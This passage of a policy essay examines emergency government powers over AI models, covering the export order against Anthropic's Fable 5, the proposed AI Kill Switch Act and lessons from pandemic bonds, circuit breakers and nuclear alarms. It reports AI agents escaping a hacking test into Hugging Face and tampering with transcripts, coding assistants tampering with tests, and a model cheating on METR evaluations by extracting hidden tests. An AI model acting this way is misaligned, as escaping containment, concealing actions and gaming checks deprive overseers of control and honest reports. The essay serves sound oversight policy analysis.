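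CAISI did test the safeguards afterwards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious hole. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, the body whose judgment Kessler cited thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. A written finding from 12 June would show what CAISI thought at the time.

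Even a perfect comparison would have settled the matter under only one of the two standards that *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes. Under an incremental standard, the government restricts a model if it lets an adversary do substantially more than other available tools do. Under a capability standard, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic's evidence was strong under the incremental standard but irrelevant under the capability standard, and the government did not say which one it was using.

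Hoefer takes the capability standard seriously. Nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, and proving that a model offers something new may take too long. The standard is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. But almost every advanced model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so they could always find a trigger, and their real decision would be which company to restrict.

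That choice matters because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted in bad faith, and Amazon's report gave him a real reason to worry. But an official who wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter, and no procedure would have exposed that motive.

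### What could have ended the order

Lutnick wrote that the licence requirement would apply "Until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order had no end date and did not describe what Anthropic could do to end it.

Officials gave several reasons outside the letter, and each implied a different condition for ending the restriction. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the jailbreak grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. If that was the reason, the restriction should have ended when Anthropic fixed the flaw. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do nothing to speed up that work. Hoefer mentions a single-source report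 that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it. Changing Fable 5's safeguards would not have addressed it.

Anthropic could have applied for licences, but under the military-intelligence regulation the Bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for sales to a hostile intelligence service, but it made licensing close to useless as a way to restore a chatbot to hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

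The order ended through private talks. Anthropic built a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick told the company that some trusted organizations could use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that this covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because the government could choose its users.

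The 26 June letter also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models, but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, when Commerce lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic announced that it would give government evaluators expanded early access to important new models, supply staff to work with the evaluators, and provide significant computing power for government testing and research.

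These are sensible commitments. Anthropic says some of them continue earlier work, and it may have wanted to make all of them anyway. But a company whose best products are offline would find it hard to refuse a government request, and nobody outside the talks could see whether the government had made one. If a judge had been required to approve any benefit obtained during a hold, as suggested earlier, at least one outsider would have known whether there was a request.

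The letter also changed how other companies would see the government's voluntary testing scheme. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked why the next company would take part, Kessler replied that companies now know that the Bureau has "tools at our disposal", so an emergency measure against one company had become a standing threat to the others. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Members of Congress had already asked what this new use of export controls would mean for the rest of the AI industry, in a letter to the Commerce Department from the office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

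### What acting quickly gained

The best argument for Lutnick's speed is that Fable 5 was already public. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks claimed, anyone who learned of it could have attacked real systems within hours. A six-week evaluation would have taken far too long, and a shutdown on Friday evening would have prevented harm over the weekend.

A three-day check before acting, like the rough finding described earlier, would have delayed the order until Monday, so acting immediately gained about three days. If Anthropic was right that weaker public models could do the same things, acting sooner prevented almost nothing, because an attacker would have used another model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety at all. That claim is probably too strong, because nobody could be sure on the Friday that the jailbreak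 was minor, but by the following week the government had had time to find out.

The harm grew over time. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was making its business less viable. Organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. Rozenshtein points out that controls covering Anthropic's foreign employees could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

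The government could have acted just as fast and done much less harm by issuing the order on Friday and requiring a finding by Monday. If the harm from a mistaken order is proportional to its length, a three-day order does a sixth of the harm of an 18-day one. An official should also need more evidence for a longer order. Under the rule described earlier, a threshold of about 5% for a three-day shutdown rises to about 23% for an 18-day one. Lutnick's order had no end date, so nobody could have done this calculation on 12 June.

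The order would have been little use against a fast takeoff. It restricted who could use two finished models, but Anthropic could still train their successors, and its American staff could still use the restricted models in research. To stop a laboratory's AI from building better AI, an official needs power over training runs and internal use, and an export control covers those only when a foreigner is involved.

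### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security power to act in this kind of crisis, through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. The details here come from the draft of 13 July, ten days before Lieu introduced the bill.

Part of the bill applies before any emergency. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring large AI companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an older version. In June, Anthropic had to turn off everything because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. Rules like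 these could have given it a narrower option.

The emergency power starts when the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. She must first consult the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but she doesn't need their agreement. She may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order.

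Preserving the weights is a good requirement, because a later reviewer can then test the same model. A court can also examine whether a response was "proportionate". But the bill lists shutdown measures only as examples of what the Secretary may order, so an ambitious Secretary could argue that a proportionate response includes changing how the company trains its models or putting officials in charge of its data centres. A drafter who wants a power to stop AI work but not to control companies should make the list exhaustive.

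| Step | Time limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
| The company asks a federal appeals court for review | 60 days after the order |
| The court rules | None |
| The Secretary reports to Congress | None |
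| The order expires | None |

The order stays in force while the company asks for reconsideration. That is right for a dangerous model, since otherwise a company could undo an emergency order by filing a request. But the reconsideration is weak, because the Secretary reviews her own decision and can refuse by not responding. The refusal comes at most seven days after the order, which is also the limit on emergency wiretaps under FISA. The order then stays in force, whereas a wiretap must end if a judge has not approved it by then.

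The first outside body with power over the order is the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The company has 60 days to file a challenge and could presumably do so much sooner, but the court has no deadline for its ruling. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the determination, the actions ordered and the company concerned, but could choose when. Congress would have no vote to confirm the order, and because the order would have no expiry date, Congress could end it only by passing a law, which the President could veto.

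The bill does require an audit of whether the company obeyed, and the Secretary may use on-site inspections and technical records for it, but nobody has to check whether the incident happened. This gap would be easy to close, because the same inspectors could check both with the same access.

A company that defies an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum fine would be ruinous for a company at the bill's minimum size, which has $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion a year in revenue, or about $137 million a day, could pay the fine out of that revenue and keep the model running. For the largest companies, the fine would matter less than the Secretary's power to refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene.

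### Testing the trigger on a takeoff inside a laboratory

Suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security learns on Friday about the unreleased model in the invented case and reaches for Lieu's bill.

She must first show that the laboratory is a "covered entity", meaning a company that operates an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, makes "such technology" available to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, an unreleased model can never count. A newly released one could not count until the year after its release, because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, released in June 2026, could not have qualified until 2027.

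On the looser reading, "such technology" means the company's large AI systems as a class. A laboratory that sells last year's model would then qualify, and the Secretary could also issue orders about its unreleased one. This seems closer to what an emergency law needs, but a company's lawyers would argue for the stricter reading, which the bill's wording supports. A start-up that trains a powerful model and sells nothing falls outside both readings. The Secretary could change this definition, since the bill requires her to update it by rule every year. Yearly updates help the law keep up with fast-moving technology, but they also allow her to extend the reach of her emergency power.

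She then needs an incident that has already occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

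A rapid gain in ability is none of these. The worrying results in the invented case came from the laboratory's confinement tests, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". So the Secretary could not issue an order on Friday. She would have to wait until the model did something wrong outside a test, and by then it might already have trained its successor.

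The testing exclusion makes sense because companies would have a strong reason to test gently if every bad test result could lead to a shutdown. But the bill could apply the exclusion only to full shutdowns and let a dangerous test result justify a hold of a few days while somebody repeats the test.

The trigger is also too broad for systems already in use. Coding assistants sometimes tamper with tests to make a failing program look correct instead of fixing the fault. An assistant that does this outside a structured test is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and hiding it from a monitor may also count as concealment. Across millions of users, something like this might happen every day. A Secretary looking for a covered incident could find one at almost any large company, and only the proportionality requirement would limit her response.

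So the trigger could fail in a serious takeoff but be easy to meet in a petty dispute with a company. It might not have covered the June case either, because Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 and the danger was that people would misuse the model rather than that it would pursue its own goals.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. Whether this would be a covered incident depends on whether the attack took place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

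OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test, because the attack happened while its evaluation was running. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might well read it to include any organized evaluation, even one that went badly wrong.

The Secretary would have a better argument that the test had stopped being red-teaming. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment" that simulates real-world conditions. Once the agents reached the internet without permission and attacked another company, the test was no longer controlled or simulated. She could add that the agents had tried to tamper with transcripts of their activity, which looks like concealment from a monitoring mechanism. On a sensible reading she should win, but a company facing a long shutdown would litigate this.

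The bill could settle this with one more sentence, ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment without authorization. Companies could still run harsh tests without fear of a shutdown, as long as they kept the tests contained.

The bill's 15-day reporting deadline is less useful. OpenAI recognized the agents as its own on 20 July, so the bill would have required its report by 4 August. The company was still investigating then, but a government that might need to freeze the agents should hear about them within hours.

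### Adding an outside check and an end date

On the day Lieu introduced his bill, Rasser published a proposal that includes several of the missing parts. Congress would create an independent agency to review AI models before release, with CAISI as its technical core. For an urgent threat, the agency would start a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order. Independent validation and a full written decision would be due within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

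The proposal also scales the response to the finding. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring, while a dangerous ability with weak safeguards could justify temporary restrictions. Under this scheme, the Amazon report would probably have led to a new classifier, as it eventually did, but without the 18 days of controls.

Seventy-two hours is very little time to evaluate an advanced model. Rasser answers that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from its pre-release review. This is convincing for a jailbreak of a public model, but less so for a jump in capability inside a laboratory, where the model may be too new for anyone outside to have tested it. CAISI, which has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, would also need far more resources.

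The proposal has a timing problem too. The 72-hour review comes before the order, so if the official in the invented case starts it on Friday afternoon, it ends on Monday afternoon, perhaps hours after the laboratory has handed its research to the model. A freeze during the review would fix this. If the alarm was false, the laboratory would lose a weekend, and the agency would still have to justify a longer freeze.

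An emergency clause also has to address existing powers. Nothing in Lieu's draft limits Commerce's use of "is informed" letters. Even if Congress added strict deadlines and independent review to the bill, an official could avoid them by sending another export letter. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to restrict access to an AI model in an emergency, with an exception for genuine exports such as sending a model's weights abroad.

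Congress has little time left to do so with this bill. It lapses unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.

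## Setting off a response automatically: the record outside AI

The Fable 5 order and the AI Kill Switch Act both leave the decision to one official. An automatic response doesn't depend on that official's decision. Governments and markets have used responses agreed in advance to release disaster money, halt share trading, prepare for nuclear retaliation and restore sanctions. Some of these responses came too late, and others were triggered too easily.

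### A pandemic fund that waited for proof

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after money was slow to arrive during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Most of the facility's funding was insurance. In July 2017 the Bank sold investors $320 million of "pandemic bonds" and arranged another $105 million of cover through swap contracts. Bondholders earned interest for three years but stood to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. That money would then go to the world's poorest countries as grants.

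According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since it began
- it had caused at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- more than one country had had at least 20 deaths
- confirmed cases made up more than 20% of the total
- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially

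A private company, AIR Worldwide, did the calculations using World Health Organization (WHO) figures. This was strict independent verification, since neither the investors nor the countries hoping for money could decide the result.

Ebola had its own version of these conditions, and an outbreak in eastern Congo, declared on 1 August 2018, soon tested them. By December, confirmed deaths had passed the level for a first payout, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a trade publication's running record of the bonds. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of health financing schemes, gives that level as 250 deaths and the payout as $45 million. But the bonds also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Four infected people crossed into Uganda in 2019 and died, and nobody there caught the disease from them. The insurance paid nothing for the outbreak,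 although WHO had recorded 2,287 deaths by the time Congo declared it over in June 2020.

The cross-border condition worked against the fund's purpose, which was to help stop outbreaks from spreading. The money couldn't be released until the outbreak had spread to another country and killed 20 people there. Uganda's success in containing the disease helped keep the insurance from paying.

Congo did get money from people who could use their judgment. The facility's separate cash fund, which could send money within days once a committee of donors approved, provided $50 million for this outbreak. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2019), the Bank had also paid out $80 million from its other emergency funds by July 2019 and was raising up to $300 million more. The facility's designers had expected the automatic part to be reliable when donors were slow, but it paid nothing in Congo,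 while donors did pay.

### How long COVID-19 took to qualify

COVID-19 did meet the conditions. For the purposes of the bonds, the outbreak began on 31 December 2019, when China reported it to WHO.

| Date in 2020 | What happened | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Iran reports 26 deaths, so a second country has passed 20 | 58 |
| 24 March | The 12-week wait ends | 84 |
| 31 March | Growth is first high enough, though nobody knows it yet | 91 |
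| 9 April | News emerges that the first calculation found no payout due | 100 |
| 16 April | AIR's second report finds every condition met | 107 |
| 27 April | The facility divides the money among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | All the money has reached them | 274 |

The 12-week wait took up most of this time. The growth test then needed two weeks of data and three more days for the report. Artemis suggests that the first calculation may have failed because it included China, where the epidemic was shrinking. The disease was by then spreading quickly through Europe, but the calculation excluded most of the continent.

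In the facility's defence, the World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62% of the world total. By that measure, the money came early in their own outbreaks. But countries that can do little testing report few cases, so the true number was probably much higher.

Delay is expensive in an epidemic. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month. Three months later, the monthly cost had risen to $71 million, and a month after that to $490 million. The COVID-19 payout was $195.84 million, about $3 million per country. Before the bonds paid, the World Bank had committed roughly $10 billion of new money to poorer countries.

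Each condition had a sensible purpose. Counting deaths made it hard to fake an outbreak, requiring a second country separated a pandemic from a local epidemic, and the growth test excluded outbreaks that were already ending. But all the conditions had to hold at once. If a real emergency has an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent conditions in time, it will meet all five only about a third of the time.

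Investors also had an incentive to add conditions, since each one made them less likely to lose their money. Tacheva and colleagues cite the campaign group Global Health Advocates, which argued that designers had to make payouts unlikely to attract investors. An AI company negotiating over the trigger for a freeze would have a similar incentive. It could propose a series of reasonable-sounding conditions that together make a freeze almost impossible.

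Verifiable triggers can be fast. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay, because its trigger was broadly the earthquake's magnitude, which instruments measured at once. The Center for Global Development says such insurance works best for dangers with a long record, such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Pandemics are harder to model because they depend so much on how people behave. An AI laboratory may have a model's test score within hours, but nobody has decades of data on which scores come before a disaster.

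### A circuit breaker that lasted four days

Share prices are very easy to measure, but China's stock-market circuit breaker still failed within a week. The rule took effect on the first trading day of 2016. A 5% rise or fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Regulators wanted to give frightened traders time to calm down.

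On that first day, 4 January, the index fell 7.02% and the market closed at about 1:28 p.m., according to International Business Times' *China halts stock trading after 7% slump activates circuit breaker* (2016). On 7 January the market closed much sooner. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reports that the 15-minute pause began at 9:42 and the market closed for the day at around 10:00, half an hour after opening. Traders had only a few minutes between the pause and the closure. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading.

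The measurement was accurate both times, and the rule operated as written. The usual explanation for the failure is the *magnet effect*, in which the approach of a halt makes people rush to trade before it comes. Suppose a trader wants to sell some shares this week and the index is down 4.8%. She could otherwise wait for a better price, but under the rule she may soon be unable to sell, so she sells now, which pushes the index closer to 5%. The pressure to sell is stronger after the pause, because another fall of about two points will prevent her from selling until the next day.

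Researchers disagree about whether this happened in China. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied both days and found that the circuit breaker failed to calm the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news, and added to volatility and speculation. They link the magnet effect near the thresholds to traders' unequal information and a shortage of buyers. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, which also used prices from within the trading day, found no magnet effect between the two thresholds.

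The disagreement may never be settled, because there were only two closures to study. Bad news also pushes prices towards a threshold, and nobody can rerun 7 January without the rule to see how far prices would have fallen anyway. Whichever side is right, the thresholds were too close together, so the pause left little room for recovery. The American equivalent applies only to falls and has thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%. It halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and the market did not fall as far as the second threshold on any of those days.

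An AI trigger could have its own magnet effect. A laboratory that sees its test scores approaching the limit might rush to finish a training run, copy the model somewhere else or give it urgent work before the freeze. Unlike a trader, the laboratory may also be able to postpone the test.

China's regulators could at least switch their rule off once they saw it failing. If nobody had been allowed to suspend it, the rule would have closed the market again the next time prices fell by 7%.

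### Giving commanders nuclear authority in advance

A nuclear attack might kill the person entitled to order a response. US President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this risk by pre-delegating authority to use nuclear weapons. According to Burr (2001), he began in the mid-1950s by approving instructions for their use in the air defence of the United States. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in late 1959 he approved instructions that let top commanders respond quickly with nuclear weapons in specified emergencies.

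The State Department's censored copy of *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains instructions to Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range bombers and missiles. One passage covers the case in which a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred" and it is impossible to contact the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The attack had to be authenticated through procedures that the president had approved, so neither a warning of approaching missiles nor a dead telephone line was enough alone. The censors removed the text describing what the commander could do next.

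Requiring both conditions was important because communications often failed. Links between Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii and Washington reportedly broke down for part of every day. The admiral in Hawaii reportedly passed his authority on to lower commanders, whose links with him were also unreliable. The condition "impossible to communicate" was therefore routinely met in the Pacific. A drafter should find out how often each part of a trigger would be met on an ordinary day.

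Eisenhower's instructions also kept part of the response reversible. The Atlantic commander had to warn the crews of his manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. Bombers, unlike missiles, could turn back even after hours in the air.

The public could not judge any of this at the time. The National Security Archive, a private research group, requested the documents in 1993 and obtained the main instructions in 2001, more than 40 years after Eisenhower approved them. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that the papers suggest Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, but that it was unclear how far down the ranks the authority went. Secrecy may have been unavoidable for war plans, but for AI it would keep outsiders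 from objecting to a rule before anyone uses it, which is the main advantage of agreeing on a response beforehand.

The Soviet Union automated more of the process. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Public accounts of it come largely from former Soviet officers, and some details remain disputed. By their accounts, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether its links to the military high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners reportedly considered leaving out the crew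 but decided against it.

There is a serious argument that Perimeter, though it sounds reckless, made war less likely. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate may fire as soon as a warning comes in, even a doubtful one. If he trusts the system to retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is true. Similarly, an official who knows that a training run will freeze automatically has less reason to seize the whole laboratory on a rumour. But the argument depends on the system not going off by mistake, and nuclear warning systems produced several false alarms.

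### Nuclear alarms that people stopped

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and missile crews went on higher alert. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

On 3 June 1980, American warning displays showed incoming missiles in numbers that changed erratically. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers again found no missiles on the sensors. The fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip.

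In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

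These cases don't prove that people are always better judges than machines. A well-designed automatic system would have compared the satellite data with radar data. Petrov relied partly on a guess about American strategy, which a small surprise attack could have proved wrong. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, so he wasn't the only safeguard.

But each alarm came from a fault that the designers had not planned for. The officers could ask whether the whole picture made sense, even in ways that no procedure covered. In 1980, a program that checked only whether the number of missiles was above zero would have passed the alarm along. In an AI emergency, a person might notice that a score signaling danger came from a test the laboratory had changed that morning.

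The Americans also began the reversible parts of their response before they knew whether the attack was real. Fighters took off and bomber crews started their engines while officers were still checking, but the Americans would not launch missiles, which could not be recalled, without confirmation. They had perhaps half an hour before a real attack would have landed. An official dealing with a laboratory would usually have days, so a lack of time is a poor reason to leave people out of an irreversible decision about AI.

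### Sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes

The UN "snapback" on Iran was an automatic response designed to get around a veto. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which lifted most UN sanctions on Iran. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them.

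The resolution therefore made the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on restoring them. Any state in the agreement could complain to the Council of "significant non-performance". If the Council didn't pass a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, the old ones returned. A single permanent member, which could normally block sanctions, could now restore them by vetoing that resolution.

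France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, only 4 of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got 4 votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, as the resolution provided.

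Compared with the pandemic bonds, the mechanism was fast and simple. The trigger was a complaint, so nobody had to measure anything or agree that the complaint was justified. In an AI clause, the equivalent would be a self-declaration followed by an automatic response. That can be dangerous, because a false complaint also starts the process. In this case the basic facts were not much in doubt. Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, when the agreement allowed 3.67%, though it said it was responding to America's 2018 withdrawal from the agreement.

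Russia, China and Iran argued that the three European countries had no right to trigger the snapback, because they had not properly used the agreement's dispute procedure and had broken their own promises to Iran. The Europeans replied that they were still parties to the agreement and had started the dispute procedure in January 2020. On 18 October 2025, the day Resolution 2231 had originally been due to end, Iran, Russia and China told the UN that the resolution and its restrictions had expired. Two permanent members of the Council were therefore refusing to recognize sanctions that the other three considered binding.

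An earlier attempt to trigger the snapback, by the United States in August 2020, had gone worse. The United States had left the agreement two years before, but argued that it still counted as a participant because Resolution 2231 listed it as one. Nearly every other member of the Council disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but most countries ignored the announcement.

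The automatic rule thus shifted the political argument from whether Iran deserved sanctions to whether a state had validly triggered them. An agreement on AI could reduce such disputes by naming the states that may complain, listing every step they must take first, and giving a court or panel a few days to check those formalities. Otherwise, a government that dislikes the result will probably attack the procedure. Even a perfectly drafted agreement can't make a powerful state enforce sanctions or freeze a laboratory on its own territory.

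The reversed vote also makes the response hard to end. Once the sanctions had returned, lifting them again required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. If an AI freeze were built the same way, a complaint from one government could start it, and a single government with a veto could then keep it in place.

### How many alarms would be real

The nuclear cases raise the question of how often an alarm for AI would be false. Even if the alarm were fairly accurate, most of its warnings could be false, because real emergencies are rare.

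Suppose an official receives a weekly reading from a system that monitors advanced AI. Each week there is a 0.5% chance of a real emergency, or about one emergency every four years. The system detects 90% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 2% of the weeks when nothing is wrong. These numbers are invented, and the emergency rate is high.

Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, she should expect 5 real emergencies and 995 quiet weeks. The system will catch 4.5 of the emergencies on average. It will also give about 20 false alarms, since 2% of 995 is 19.9. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

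4.5 / (4.5 + 19.9) ≈ 18%

More than four in five alarms are false, and the official faces about one false alarm a year. If she monitors five laboratories separately and each system has the same error rate, she faces about five a year.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common emergencies are. If the weekly chance of an emergency is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, only about 2% of alarms are real; if it is 5%, about 70% are. Nobody knows the true figure for AI, so nobody can judge how far to trust an alarm from the test's accuracy alone.

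A second test can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the response starts only when two systems, each with the error rates above, give an alarm in the same week. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one every 48 years, and about 91% of the alarms are real. However, the pair misses 19% of real emergencies, compared with 10% for a single system. Each further condition increases the share missed, as the pandemic bonds showed.

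Independent checks are also hard to achieve. In 1979, a second screen showing the same exercise data would have seemed to confirm the attack. The officers learned that the alarm was false by checking the sensors, which the exercise data had not affected. Two tests of an AI model could share a fault in the same way if both use the laboratory's scoring software, or if the model can recognize both as tests and behaves differently during them.

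### What an unreliable alarm can safely start

Under the rule for acting on incomplete evidence described earlier, an alarm that is right 18% of the time justifies a response if waiting in a real emergency would do more than about 4.4 times the harm of responding to a false alarm. A short freeze meets this condition, but seizing a laboratory does not.

| Automatic response | What one false alarm a year would cost | Can it bear that rate? |
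|---|---|---|
| Alert the official, save the records and start an investigation | Staff time | Yes |
| Freeze one training run for 3 days | Less than 1% of the laboratory's year | Yes |
| Freeze it for 10 days | About 3% of the year | Probably, with compensation |
| Shut the laboratory's models down for 90 days | A quarter of the year, and many of its customers | No |
| Seize the laboratory or delete a model | Damage that may be permanent | No |

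A response that takes little effort can be worth triggering at far worse odds than these. In the week of 17 to 23 June 2020, as Congo's Ebola outbreak was ending, health workers received an average of 2,790 alerts a day about possible cases. According to WHO, they investigated over 99% of them within 24 hours. An average of 428 a day looked serious enough to need specialized care and a laboratory test. There had been no new confirmed case since April, so in that sense all of those alerts were false. The system was still worth running because checking an alert took little effort and missing one case could have restarted the epidemic.

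This was the same outbreak for which the pandemic insurance never paid. The insurance required proof of a disaster before any payout, whereas the health workers would visit on suspicion alone and save the more expensive steps for alerts that still looked worrying afterwards. This worked because they had eight laboratories and enough staff to keep up. A monitoring team with three people and no laboratory would soon have started ignoring alerts, and an AI institute that has to investigate every alarm needs to be large enough to handle the false ones too.

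A short freeze is the strongest response in the table that can reasonably start without a human decision. Somebody still needs authority to lift it as soon as anyone finds a fault. The freeze should also be confidential at first, where possible. If a laboratory's customers or a rival government hear of every alarm, some may react before anyone has checked it, and lifting the freeze won't undo what they did.

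Even a much better alarm would not be good enough to trigger an irreversible response. With the error rates above, a system that automatically deleted models would have roughly a 65% chance of deleting one by mistake within its first year. Reducing that chance to 1% over ten years would require a weekly false-alarm rate of about 1 in 52,000, or one false alarm every thousand years. Nobody could confirm such a rate just by running the system and waiting. People would have to trust the designers' calculations, which are unlikely to account for errors such as somebody loading a training tape into the wrong computer.

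## Building automatic responses for AI

An official can automate a short freeze only if it has a definite trigger. AI companies have been trying to define such triggers since September 2023, when Anthropic, working with METR, published the first policy built on the if-then commitments mentioned earlier. Under one such commitment, a company might use a set of laboratory problems to test whether a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If it could, the company would need a working filter that blocks requests for such help before releasing the model.

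Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of these commitments in 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, he argued that people can agree on them even if they disagree about how soon the danger will come. Twelve companies had published policies of this kind by December 2025. Of the twenty companies that committed to publishing one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, eight had not done so.

Under an if-then commitment, a company's managers read the test results and can use some judgment in deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. An automatic response removes that step, so the test has to produce a clear number, and everyone has to agree beforehand on how to calculate it.

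### One model with three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR calculated the result in three ways. Suppose a clause freezes any model whose task length exceeds 24 hours:

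| How METR treats cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

If task length doubles every four months, it takes about 18 months to grow from 11.3 hours to 270. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes the result as much as 18 months of progress would.

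Choosing a rule in advance would not settle whether the figure is above or below 24 hours, because the intervals in the first two rows both include 24 hours. The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

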